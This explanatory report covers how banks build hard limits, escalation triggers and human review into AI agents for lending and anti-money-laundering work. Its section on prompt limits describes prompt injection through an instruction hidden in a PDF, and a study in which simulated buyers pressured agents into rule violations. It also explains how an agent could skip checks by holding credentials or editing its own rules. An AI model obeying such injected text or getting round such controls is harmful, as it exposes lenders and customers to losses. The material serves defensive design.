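# Hard limits and automatic escalation to human reviewers in AI agents for credit underwriting and anti-money-laundering monitoring

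## How loans are approved, how money laundering is monitored, and where AI agents come in

Credit underwriting means deciding whether to lend to an applicant, how much, and on what terms. Anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring means watching customers' transactions for signs that someone is using the bank to make the proceeds of crime look legitimate. Banks have automated parts of both for decades with fixed rules and statistical scores, and in the mid-2020s they also began to use AI agents. An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out a multi-step task by calling tools, such as a database search, and can take actions such as closing an alert or approving a loan.

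### A personal loan, from application to notice

When a person applies online for a four-year loan of $10,000, the lender first collects details of their identity, income, job and housing costs from the application form. It also gets their credit file from a credit bureau, a company that records how people have repaid earlier debts. Software checks that the person exists, that the documents match the form and that nothing points to fraud.

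A scoring model then turns the data into a score that represents the probability that the applicant will stop repaying. The model is a formula that the lender or the bureau has fitted to past loans. The lender chooses a cut-off based on expected profit. If a loan earns the lender m when the borrower repays and costs it L when the borrower defaults, a loan with default probability p makes money on average when (1 − p) × m > p × L, or equivalently when p < m / (m + L). With a profit of $800 on a good loan and a loss of $6,000 on a bad one (invented figures), the lender breaks even at a default probability of about 12%.

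The lender then applies policy rules. Some are knock-out rules, which decline an application whatever its score, for instance because the applicant is under age, is in bankruptcy, or would have to spend more than a set share of income on debt. Many lenders have long automated clear approvals and refusals. Applications near the cut-off or with inconsistent documents go to an underwriter, who may ask for payslips, correct an error, offer a smaller loan, approve or refuse.

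The applicant then receives either a loan agreement or a notice of refusal. US credit law treats a refusal as an adverse action, a term that also covers comparable unfavourable decisions, and requires the lender to give reasons for it. *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (The Legal 500, 2026) notes that these must be the specific principal reasons, whatever technology the lender used. For example, a lender can cite three missed payments in the past year, but it cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

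### A transaction alert, from trigger to report

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body of US supervisors, describes the path of an alert in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of its manual for bank examiners. BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.

Suppose a customer with a $3,000 monthly salary receives $60,000 and sends most of it abroad within two days. The bank's monitoring system raises an alert, a notice that a transaction or customer may be suspicious. An analyst then compares the transfer with what the bank knows about the customer. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a technical paper, treats this first review as a choice between closing the alert as explainable, keeping the customer under watch, and opening a case for deeper investigation. An inheritance or a house sale would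 explain the $60,000, and FFIEC lists both among the legitimate events that set off alerts.

If no explanation turns up, an investigator reviews the account history, the other parties to the transfers and public sources, and writes a recommendation. One person or a committee then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. For transactions of $5,000 or more, the bank needs only to know, suspect or have reason to suspect that they may involve money laundering, or to find no reasonable explanation for them. It does not have to establish that a crime took place. The bank has 30 calendar days to file from when a review finds the activity suspicious, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The days an alert waits for its first review do not count, but FFIEC expects banks to finish that review within a reasonable time.

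If the bank decides not to file a report, it closes the case, sometimes with little written record. The manual recommends that banks record why they did not file. FinCEN had encouraged this without requiring it, and the FAQ that FinCEN and the supervisors issued in October 2025 leaves the choice to the bank (NCUA, 2025). If the bank keeps a record, a short statement is usually enough. If the bank files a report, it must not tell the customer, and it decides separately whether to close the account.

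Thomson Reuters counts roughly 300,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in each month of 2025. The average community bank files fewer than one a week, while the largest institutions file more than 500 a day.

### Two errors in each process, and who bears them

When a lender approves a loan that goes bad, it loses money, and the borrower is left with a debt they can't afford and a damaged credit file. A lender can also refuse someone who would have repaid. This mostly hurts the applicant, who pays more for a loan elsewhere or gets none. The lender also misses out on profit, but the loss doesn't appear in its accounts because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The records used to fit the next scoring model therefore come mainly from applicants approved under the previous one.

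In monitoring, a bank can close a case that it should have reported. This harms the victims of the underlying crime first, and the bank faces consequences only if supervisors or police later discover the mistake. Only rough estimates exist of how much goes undetected. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* cites Interpol for a detection rate of about 2% of global financial crime flows, and the other 98% must include much money that never set off an alert. A missed case, in lending or in monitoring, is one that the system cleared but a correct review would have stopped.

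The opposite error is to investigate an innocent customer, which takes up an analyst's time. The customer may have to answer questions about private affairs, wait for a delayed payment or lose the account. If the bank files a report, secrecy rules keep the customer from learning of it, whereas a refused borrower receives reasons and can dispute them.

US law also affects whether a bank would rather file an unnecessary report or miss a necessary one. A statute shields banks from civil liability for the reports they file, so an unnecessary report carries little legal risk. A bank that decides not to file also has some protection, because FFIEC tells examiners not to criticise the decision if the bank followed an established process, unless the failure to file is significant or comes with evidence of bad faith. This emphasis on sound process over any single outcome matters once an agent carries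 out part of the process.

### Why most alerts are false

Most alerts are false mainly because few customers launder money. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 launder money, and its monitoring system flags 80 of those 100 and 1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and they overstate how well real systems perform. Even so, the system would flag 999 innocent customers and 80 launderers, so about 93% of its alerts would be false. With a stricter threshold, it would raise fewer false alerts but also miss some of the 80 launderers.

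Examiners following FFIEC procedures also check that a bank has not set its number of alerts solely to suit its current staffing.

Measured rates of false alerts are hard to find. People in the industry cite figures above 90%, often without a count to support them, and the rate depends heavily on the system. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of the research literature, attributes a large share of false alerts to rule-based monitoring but doesn't give a single figure. It also reports a 2020 study at the Norwegian bank DNB in which a machine-learning model cut manual reviews by 51% but missed 20% of suspicious cases.

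A production figure for false alerts from July 2026 is much lower than the industry's. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. With the new system, the share of alerts that proved worth pursuing rose from 61% to 89%, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. False alerts therefore fell from 39% to 11% of the total, or from about 82 a month to about 33. The system targets one pattern of crime, so its rate does not carry over to a bank's general monitoring. The rate also does not measure how many mules the system missed.

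### Rules, scores and agents

Three kinds of software do this work, and many banks run all of them together.

A fixed rule is a written condition, such as "flag cash deposits above $10,000 in a day". It gives the same result every time and anyone can read it, but it is easy to evade. The FFIEC gives the example of a filter set at exactly that level, which misses customers who deposit slightly less to stay below the reporting threshold.

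A predictive model produces a score. Because the developer fits the model to past cases, it can pick up combinations of factors that nobody thought to write a rule for, but its results are somewhat harder for the bank to explain. The score has no effect until the bank sets a threshold for it.

A language-model agent works with text and tools. For the $60,000 transfer, it might query the account history, look up the recipients, search the news, compare the findings with bank policy and write the case file with a recommendation. If the bank has given it permission, it can also close the alert. Unlike a scoring model, it can write a fact into the file that no document supports. According to The Legal 500, agents also raise questions about authority, access, stopping rules and logging that a score does not. US bank supervisors' revised guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026, covers quantitative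 models but not generative or agentic AI, which remain subject to other supervisory expectations.

The money-mule system combines different kinds of model. A predictive model flags suspected mule accounts, a language model writes an explanation of each alert, and analysts make the final decision.

### What agents do in banks in 2026

Most agents in use prepare cases for people to decide. In corporate lending, AI tools read financial statements, flag possible breaches of loan terms, summarise documents and draft the memorandum that goes to the credit committee. A tool can shift from preparing decisions to making them without anyone choosing that change. The Legal 500 describes a hypothetical bank that buys a tool to enter figures from company accounts. The tool begins to flag risks, then to draft memoranda, and eventually the bank's risk ratings follow its output, although nobody has updated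 the credit policy.

In AML, the opportunity for agents is in the work that follows an alert. 1LoD's *2025 Financial Crime Benchmarking Survey and Report* (2026), sponsored by the compliance-software vendor WorkFusion, found that first-stage monitoring is largely automated, but people still do most of the alert investigation and SAR filing. Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025), a survey of 125 banks and similar institutions published with the AML vendor Hawk, found that 21% used agents in case management and investigations, 11% in transaction monitoring and 4% in regulatory reporting.

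Surveys that ask about agents in any part of the business, not only in financial crime, give figures anywhere from 18% to 80%:

- The UK's financial regulators found the most. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported on 26 October 2026 that 80% of the 105 firms that answered their full survey had deployed agents.
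- Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which had support from the UK Foreign Office, put adoption at 52% of financial firms, with 29% still piloting and 23% further along.
- Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their local affiliates in July and August 2026. As reported in HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, 30% used agents and another 25% were piloting them.
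- EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* reports an American Banker survey, which the voice-AI company SoundHound AI commissioned, with 18% of banking leaders describing their bank as actively deploying agents and 33% as running pilots.

Much of the difference between the surveys probably comes from their different respondents and definitions of an agent. A coding assistant counts towards the British 80%, as would a tool that approves loans. The Cambridge figure of 54% for AI in credit risk modelling includes ordinary scoring models, so it doesn't measure the use of agents alone.

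Only 2% of the UK firms reported agents with broad autonomy, and most deployed agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's reading of the same results, adds that fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. The results cover only participating firms, but they suggest that agents rarely decided loans or closed AML cases alone in the UK in late 2026.

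### Hard limits, escalation and human review

Banks that give an agent some power to act have two main ways to contain it. A hard limit is a rule enforced by ordinary code outside the language model, which the agent cannot override. The code might reject any loan approval above $25,000, or any attempt to close an alert on a customer with a previous SAR. A knock-out rule is a hard limit only if such code enforces it, because a language model can fail to follow a rule that appears only in its instructions.

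Escalation means handing a case to a human reviewer before any action takes effect. The trigger is often an escalation threshold, the risk or confidence score at which a case goes to a person. A lender might escalate every application with an estimated default probability between 8% and 15% and let the agent decide the rest. AML staff also use "escalation" to mean moving an alert into a full investigation, which an agent could do without involving a person.

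Human review is the wider term and covers any examination of a case by a person who can change the result. It may happen before the decision takes effect or weeks later, when an auditor samples closed alerts. The timing matters because some results are hard to reverse. A lender can reconsider a refusal, but money that has left the country after an alert was wrongly closed is seldom recovered.

Firms and regulators already differ over which decisions on a loan or an alert may take effect before a person has reviewed them. Participants in the discussions behind the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) thought that agents make it harder to keep a person in every loop, and several wanted more weight on testing and monitoring outcomes. The Hong Kong regulator wants controls in proportion to what an application may do and the harm it could cause, and does not ask for human approval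 of every action. McKinsey goes further and describes agents that take investigations from alert to closure, while people handle exceptions, oversight and coaching. The FCA expects human oversight, escalation triggers and senior managers who are personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). None of them objects to an agent that gathers documents.

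## How hard limits are built into an agent

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a hard limit

A lender that lets an agent approve loans can instruct it never to approve more than $25,000 by writing this limit in the prompt, the text that the language model receives with each case. The model will usually comply, but the prompt also contains the applicant's letter and uploaded documents, which affect its answer too. An applicant might describe an emergency so movingly that the model makes an exception, or might use a technique called prompt injection, such as hiding an instruction in a PDF to disregard earlier instructions.

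Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, tested how well such an instruction works. They had a sales agent negotiate prices with 50 simulated buyers, most of whom tried to make it break its rules. Some buyers invented a crisis to get a price below the seller's minimum. Others tried to get the seller's bank details, or announced a system reset and demanded a refund. With no controls, the agent broke a rule in 94% of the negotiations. With the rules in its prompt, it broke one in 98%. The difference is only two negotiations out of 50, so the instruction may not have made matters worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

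An instruction is not enough to enforce a cap on lending, because the cap has to hold every time and an instruction can only make violations less likely. This is true even though ordinary loan applicants would provoke far fewer violations than these buyers, and newer models may follow instructions more closely.

### From proposal to execution

A hard limit works because the model's output counts only as a proposal. Suppose an agent with a limit of $25,000 wants to approve a loan of $32,000:

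1. The agent writes its proposal in a fixed format, with separate fields for the action, the applicant, the amount and the term.
2. Code outside the model reads these fields and fetches whatever else the rules require, such as the applicant's existing debt to the lender.
3. The code tests the proposal against each rule and finds that $32,000 is over the limit.
4. The code can approve a proposal, revise it, block it or escalate it. It escalates this one, and the loan waits for an underwriter.
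5. When the code does approve a loan, a separate program pays it out. The agent has no direct access to the lending system.
6. The code records the proposal, the rules it applied and the result.

Shi and colleagues express the same sequence as a function. At step t the agent makes a raw proposal, d_raw. The control layer takes in the proposal, the history of the interaction, the current state s and the constraints it can observe. It returns an outcome, a record for auditors and the action to execute, d_exec. The state then changes according to

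s(t+1) = E(s(t), d_exec(t)),

where E is the environment, which for a bank means its accounts and systems. Because d_raw does not appear in the equation, nothing the model writes can change an account without passing the check. The check has a limit of its own, since it can apply only the constraints it can observe. If a borrower has concealed a debt to another lender, the code can't count it.

Shi and colleagues compared six arrangements on the same 50 buyers:

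| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Deals within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% |
| Rules in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Code that guards only the minimum price | 42% | 50% |
| Conventional security monitor that blocks violations | 0% | 62% |
| Their control layer, without revision of blocked offers | 0% | 60% |
| Their control layer, with revision | 0% | 94% |

Code stops only what its rules cover, and the guard on the minimum price left violations in 42% of negotiations, presumably because many buyers were after something other than a low price. The two arrangements that blocked forbidden offers without revising them were safe but lost many deals, and their negotiations lasted more than eight rounds on average instead of three. With revision, the code replaced a forbidden offer with the nearest permitted one. For example, if the seller's minimum was $90, an offer of $85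 became $90.

A lender can't simply copy that method. An applicant who needs $32,000 for a new roof may have no use for an automatic offer of $25,000, and an underwriter could look for a better solution. The experiment doesn't test that kind of referral. Shi and colleagues count 48 "escalations" in their main test, but code rewrote the offer each time and no person saw it. The controls also reduced the seller's average reward (its margin over the minimum price, less a small charge per round) from 26.95 to 18.39 with GPT-5.4, though the reward rose slightly with another model, Qwen-3.5.

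These limits depend on keeping the agent that proposes actions separate from the component that authorises them. If the agent has a password for the lending system, it can skip the check, and if it can edit the rules file, it can raise its own limit. Only the authorising component should therefore have the password, and people outside the agent's reach should control the rules. The component should also tie its approval to the exact action, so that permission to pay $20,000 into one account can't be used for a payment into another. It should decide from the fields alone, because if it were a second language model that read the first one's reasons, a persuasive letter could sway both.

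### Limits on a single action

The simplest limit is to withhold a tool. An agent that prepares investigations needs to read account histories, but it doesn't need a function for closing alerts. Permissions can also keep information confidential. The US regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, published in the eCFR, forbids a bank to disclose a suspicious activity report (SAR) or any information that would reveal that one exists. Denying the agent that writes to customers access to SAR files and investigators' notes is safer than instructing it not to mention SARs, because it can't disclose information it never received.

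If permission to use a tool is the only control, an agent that may approve loans could approve one of any size. Lenders commonly cap the amount that a human underwriter can approve alone, and they can do the same for an agent. The code should apply the limit to the borrower's total debt to the lender, not just to the new loan. Otherwise, an agent with a $25,000 limit could approve two $20,000 loans to the same person.

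Knock-out rules need more care, because they decline an application outright. Blocking an approval that is too large usually just delays the loan, but an applicant declined for a bankruptcy that belongs to someone with the same name loses the loan. A lender can soften such a rule by having it block automatic approval and send the application to a person instead of declining it.

The code also needs to handle missing data. A rule that declines applicants whose debt payments exceed 45% of income can't work if the income field is empty, and badly written code may then let the application through. The safer default is to treat a missing value, or an action that no rule covers, as a failed check.

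### Limits on many actions together

An agent can stay within the limit on each loan and still do great damage. If it handles 40 applications an hour and a fault makes it approve all of them, a limit of $25,000 per loan would still let it commit up to $1 million an hour.

A cumulative exposure cap limits the total amount an agent can approve in a day. Before approving a loan of amount x, the code checks that A + x ≤ C, where A is the amount the agent has already approved that day and C is the daily cap. With a cap of $2 million, the faulty agent would run for at least two hours before reaching the cap, but could not lend more than $2 million in a day. If several copies of the agent work at once, two of them might read the same value of A and both pass the check, so the code must test the total and reserve the money in a single step. In AML monitoring, a bank could cap the total value of the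 transactions in alerts that an agent closes without review.

The bank measures how often the agent normally approves loans or closes alerts, and code suspends the agent when either rate rises or falls too far. This stop can also catch an agent that wrongly refuses applicants, which a cap on lending misses because refusals do not count toward it.

Suppose an agent normally closes 90% of alerts as false. In a batch of 200, the bank would expect 180 closures, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. If the code suspends the agent at three standard deviations above the average, it does so at 193 closures. An agent working normally would reach that number about once in 2,000 batches if the alerts were independent of one another, but often they aren't. A change to the monitoring system can produce a wave of false alerts in one day, and the code would suspend the agent for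 correctly closing them.

With a batch of 200, the same test would seldom detect a small fault, such as the agent closing one extra alert in every hundred, which would raise its closure rate from 90% to 91%. A larger batch would detect smaller changes, but the agent would close more alerts before anyone noticed. A rate stop therefore protects against sudden breakdowns, and the bank has to find slow or rare errors in other ways.

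### An insurance system and its weak point

Singh and Bhowmick (2026), in *Governing the Edge*, built a prototype that enforces limits between the steps of underwriting insurance for commercial buildings and vehicles. Six of its ten rules are hard stops, such as those for a location insured for more than $10 million or a driver with two or more major violations in three years. The other four trigger warnings, for example when the average age of the vehicles is high.

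Language models first read the application, extract the facts and estimate the risks. Ordinary code then checks the six hard stops before a model judges the warnings. If a hard stop applies, the application skips the pricing step and goes to a human underwriter, however confident the system is.

One test case was a courier firm whose main driver had been convicted once of drunk driving and once of reckless driving, and had caused an accident. The code read "3" in the field for violations, compared it with the limit and sent the case to a person with a recommendation to decline. For comparison, Singh and Bhowmick gave the case to a stronger model in a single prompt, and that model overlooked the violations and quoted a premium of $5,200.

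On 20 synthetic cases, for which one expert set the correct answers, the prototype got all six hard-stop cases right and the single prompt got five. The prototype scored lower overall, at 70% against 75%, because it did badly where a model had to judge warnings or doubtful cases. It also took about four and a half minutes per case, compared with six seconds for the single prompt. Six cases are too few to establish an error rate, but the results fit the design, since the system followed the rules that code applied and its accuracy elsewhere depended on the model.

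The remaining weakness is that the code may receive wrong facts. Singh and Bhowmick say a hard-stop result can be wrong only if the fields were extracted incorrectly, and a language model extracts them. In the courier case, the model found and counted the violations in the documents, and the code only compared the count with 2. If the model had written "1", the firm would have passed. The prototype runs the model at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly the same each time, but a model can misread a form the same way every time.

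Singh and Bhowmick plan to have the rules use verified records from outside sources instead. Their prototype calls a tool for driving records, but the tool returns invented data and the hard stops don't use it. A lender could do the same by taking debt figures from the credit bureau and income from a payroll provider. It could also have two separate programs extract a critical figure and escalate the case if the results differ.

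Insurance differs from lending in its main risk, which is claims rather than default, and in the laws that apply. The order of the steps could carry over to a loan, but the scores provide little evidence of how a lender's own system would perform.

### Finding the rules in a bank's own policy

Before code can enforce a bank's rules, someone has to find them, and they may be scattered over many pages. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype for this during an internship at Erste Bank in Austria. The prototype deals with corporate loans, for which account managers write long applications that must follow the bank's lending policy. The policy has 90 numbered paragraphs on 50 pages, and one of its annexes lists 16 exceptions that the bank may permit if the application states them openly.

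In the first step, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) went through the paragraphs one by one, kept those that set requirements for the application's content, and turned them into structured rules. Voboril ran this step five times. Each run produced 34 to 36 rules, and 33 of the 37 different rules appeared in all five runs, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. For the second step, she used the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs.

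That step checked 11 real loan applications against each of the 36 rules, 396 checks in all. The model had to justify each verdict with evidence from the application. It marked 290 checks as compliant, 41 as policy exceptions and 38 as non-compliant. Another 25 lacked information, mostly because the rule referred to documents the model couldn't open, and the model passed the remaining 2 to a person.

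The checker flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew of in these applications. In one of the two misses, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application mentioned the exception openly. The other miss concerned covenants, which are promises by the borrower, such as keeping its debts below a certain level. The new loan had none, but the application ended with a list of covenants from an earlier loan, and the model couldn't determine which loan they belonged to.

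The first miss is fairly harmless, because a reviewer would see the exception in the application. The second could mislead a credit committee about the bank's protection. The checker also found problems that people had overlooked, including missing collateral and an empty section on environmental risk.

Voboril did not count the false alarms but reports that the checker flags too much rather than too little. She and an expert examined only selected findings. Across the 11 applications, 106 checks did not come out as compliant, or nearly ten per application, though some of them overlap. All 11 applications contained known exceptions, so the results don't show how many warnings a clean application would produce.

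A language model makes every verdict in the checker, so the checker is not a hard limit. Voboril presents it as an aid to reviewers. The first step could still help a bank build hard limits, because experts can inspect and correct the extracted rules before anyone uses them. Programmers could then code the exact rules, such as a maximum probability of default. A rule that requires an adequate analysis of an industry would be harder to code.

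As instructed, the model also discarded the paragraphs on who may approve a loan and when a second person must agree. They don't concern the content of an application, but they are the rules a bank would need to put into code if it gave an agent authority to approve loans.

### Reporting thresholds in US law, and structuring

A bank sets most of its limits itself, but the law fixes some. Under eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, a US bank must file a currency transaction report for any cash transaction of more than $10,000. The report does not imply suspicion. The bank must also total a customer's cash deposits and, separately, withdrawals over each business day. Ordinary code can do nearly all of this, so an agent doesn't need to make these decisions.

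The threshold for SARs is harder to automate. Code can check whether a transaction reaches the general $5,000 minimum, but somebody has to judge whether it is suspicious. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, the threshold is $25,000 for some suspected violations, depending partly on whether the bank can identify a suspect, and there is no minimum when the bank suspects its own insiders.

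These amounts still applied in autumn 2026, but in July the director of FinCEN had said that officials might raise them (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that his department was working on increases that would take account of how long a bank had known a customer. If that becomes law, the limit in the code could differ between customers.

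The $10,000 threshold is public, and some people split their cash deposits to stay below it, which is called structuring. Suppose a customer deposits $27,000 in cash in three parts of $9,000. The bank adds together deposits made on the same day, so it files a currency transaction report if he makes all three in one day, but not if he spreads them over three days, because no daily total exceeds $10,000.

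If the customer structured his deposits to avoid the report, he still broke the law. eCFR's *Structured transactions* bans structuring for that purpose, even if the money was legally obtained. Because the deposits total more than $5,000, the bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if it suspects that purpose.

Cash deposits near $10,000 don't prove that a customer is hiding something, since a shop may take in about $9,000 in cash every day and bank it each evening. In their October 2025 FAQ, NCUA, FinCEN and the other regulators say that transactions near $10,000 are not by themselves enough to require a SAR. A bank can use code to add up each customer's cash over, say, ten days, raise an alert, and prevent an agent from closing that alert alone. Deciding whether the customer was hiding something still takes judgement.

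### The objection that people can game fixed limits

Anyone who learns a hard limit can stay just within it, and structuring is the best-known case. A broker who learns that an agent approves loans of up to $25,000 can submit applications for $24,900. Shi and colleagues concede that a buyer who worked out their seller's minimum price could hold out for exactly that price, but they did not test this. A score that combines many factors is harder to exploit because an applicant can't easily see which change would alter the result.

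A hard limit still restricts what anyone gains by gaming it. The broker gets at most $24,900 per loan, and caps per borrower, per broker and per day restrict how often he can repeat this. Staff may also notice an unusual number of applications just below the limit. A bank can keep its own limits confidential and change them when people seem to have learned them, which Congress and the Treasury can't do with a published threshold.

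But the authorities can lower a threshold where they suspect evasion. According to PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch*, FinCEN ordered certain money services businesses near the south-west border, a category that includes currency exchangers, to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more between March and September 2026. Splitting $27,000 to avoid a report would then take at least 28 transactions instead of three. The lower threshold also produces reports on many people who have done nothing wrong.

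US law combines the cash threshold, which anyone can calculate, with a duty to report suspicious behaviour, which has no exact boundary. A bank can likewise put a fixed limit on an agent and use scores and investigation to look for people who stay just within it. Some people will still evade detection. The legal definition of structuring includes deposits at several banks, but each bank sees mainly the deposits made with it, so a customer who uses three banks may never trigger an alert at any of them.

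### The objection that fixed limits discriminate

A fixed rule treats every case that meets its condition the same way, which can be unfair when the condition affects one group more than others. The Massachusetts Attorney General raised this objection against Earnest Operations, a company that makes and refinances student loans. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that Earnest settled in July 2025, agreeing to pay $2.5 million and change its practices. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation.

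The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes a knock-out rule that the company used until June 2023. The rule automatically declined applicants who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders). It applied at the first stage, before applicants had submitted a full application or Earnest had considered whether they could repay. The Attorney General alleged that the rule created a risk of discrimination by national origin, in violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending.

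The rule declined every applicant without a green card, as its designers intended. This made the problem worse because even a strong application could not reach a person who might have made an exception. If an underwriter had held the same view of these applicants, a strong application might have changed his mind, or a colleague might have decided differently.

Giving people more discretion would not necessarily solve the problem, because the same settlement also contains allegations about how underwriters used their discretion. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any departure from its model's recommendation. Until 2018, according to the Attorney General, underwriters overrode the model as they saw fit, on both approvals and interest rates. Staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages, and some applicants in similar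 financial circumstances got different results. The software did not enforce the written policy, so underwriters could ignore it, just as an agent can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt.

The Attorney General also objected to Earnest's refinancing model, which until September 2017 gave weight to the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. She alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Fixed rules, model scores and personal judgement therefore all drew allegations of unfairness.

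Discrimination is easier to find in a knock-out rule, because a lender can run the rule over past applications and compare how many people it would decline in each group before putting it into use. Earnest's settlement relies on this kind of testing and doesn't ban knock-out rules in general. The company must stop using its rule on green cards and make sure that no model reproduces it. For every other knock-out rule, it must keep an inventory of the features, thresholds and dates of use, test the rule every year for fair lending and make one person responsible for the work. Such tests still depend on someone choosing the right comparison, and a lender may not know its applicants' national origin.

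Part of the case relied on the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a lender can break the law with a neutral rule that disproportionately harms one group, even without intending to discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under the act, has since removed this doctrine from them with effect from 21 July 2026, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether the courts will agree with the agency's reading. Massachusetts brought its case under its own consumer protection law, which it can still enforce, although several of its allegations relied on the federal act.

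Federal regulators have also changed their emphasis on immigration status. In July 2026 three of them issued guidance on the potentially higher credit risk of lending to people not legally authorised to work in the United States, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). That group is narrower than the one Earnest turned away, because many people without a green card have visas that allow them to work. WilmerHale warns that state authorities or a later administration may examine how banks justify asking about immigration status.

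## How to decide which cases go to a person

Hard limits cover cases that a bank can describe in advance. An agent can stay within every limit and still approve a loan that goes bad or close an alert that deserved an investigation. So the bank also has to choose which of the remaining cases a person should review before the agent acts.

### Seven triggers for escalation

The table gives an invented credit example and AML example for each trigger.

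| Trigger | Loan application | Money-laundering alert |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory category | The loan is over $25,000 | The customer has a previous SAR |
| Low confidence | The estimated default probability is close to the lender's break-even point | The agent sees a 4% chance that the alert is suspicious, which is too high for it to close the alert alone |
| Unfamiliar case | The applicant earns a whole year's income in one fishing season | The money moved through a payment app that appears in no past alert |
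| Missing or conflicting evidence | The payslips show $4,000 a month and the bank statements show $2,500 | The customer says the $60,000 came from a house sale, but there is no record of one |
| Disagreement between models | The credit score favours approval, but a model that reads the documents recommends refusal | One agent would close the alert, and a second finds a transfer that nobody has explained |
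| Random sample | Code picks 2% of the applications that the agent would otherwise decide alone | Code picks 2% of the alerts that the agent would otherwise close |
| Customer request | The applicant asks for a person to decide | A customer whose payment is on hold asks for a person to look at it |

Ordinary code can enforce mandatory categories, random samples and customer requests, because each depends on a plain fact or a random draw. The other triggers usually depend on something a model produces, so they can fail when the model does.

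A model can give a confident prediction for a case unlike any in its training data. If a lender fitted its score to people with a monthly salary, the formula will still produce a default probability for a fisherman without one, and that probability may look reassuringly low. The lender needs a separate test of how much an application differs from past ones. Montreuil's thesis, *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, names finance among the fields in which failures on unfamiliar inputs are a critical limitation.

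*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a prototype that uses missing evidence and disagreement between two agents as triggers for human review. The first agent drafts a recommendation and flags missing or ambiguous information. The second checks the draft against the documents and lists unsupported assumptions, and the first agent then revises the draft once. If the agents disagree or uncertainty is high, the system hands the case to an underwriter.

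On 500 test cases, the critic raised the share of correct recommendations from 92% to 96% and cut the number of risky applications the system would have accepted from 18 to 5. An underwriter makes the final decision on every case in this design, so the gains come from better drafts and don't show that the triggers pick the right cases. Both agents also run on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and may make the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that a case is safe, though disagreement is a good reason to escalate it.

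Having a person review a random sample of cases can reveal mistakes that set off no other trigger. If an agent closes an alert and nobody looks at it again, the bank never learns whether the agent was right. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, deals with the same problem for blocked payments, since nobody finds out whether a payment that never went through was fraudulent.

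The share of cases checked at random affects reviewers' total workload. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated random checks on online payments, with results arriving after three days. The procedure let the model approve payments alone only where past checks showed few enough errors. When analysts checked 5% of payments at random, they had to review 27.0% of all payments in total, because there was too little evidence to let the model handle many of them alone. The total fell to 23.2% with a 10% sample, but rose to 37.6% with a 30% sample because the random checks made up much of the work. The best rate depends on the data, and was 20% for a set of blockchain transactions with money-laundering labels when results arrived immediately.

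A customer can request human review even when nothing suggests a mistake. If the request arrives after the decision has taken effect, it leads to a later review rather than an escalation.

### When it is cheaper to close an alert without review

A bank that escalates on low confidence can derive its escalation threshold from costs. Let p be the probability that an alert is suspicious, M the cost of a missed case, c the cost of a review, and h the share of suspicious cases that a reviewer catches.

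If the agent closes the alert, the expected cost is p × M. If a person reviews it, the bank pays c and still misses a share 1 − h of the suspicious cases, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − h) × M. Closing is cheaper when

p × M < c + p × (1 − h) × M,

which simplifies to

p × h × M < c.

The left side is the loss a review would prevent on average, and the right side is the cost of the review. For illustration, suppose a review costs $50 and a missed case costs $5,000. With a perfect reviewer (h = 1), the agent may close alerts whose probability of being suspicious is below 50 / 5,000, or 1%. With a reviewer who catches half of the suspicious cases (h = 0.5), the threshold is 50 / 2,500, or 2%.

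A worse reviewer should see fewer cases. The bank pays the same $50 for a review that finds half as much, so an alert has to be more suspicious to justify the expense. Better training or more time per case would raise h and make more alerts worth reviewing. The bank has to measure h by testing its own reviewers.

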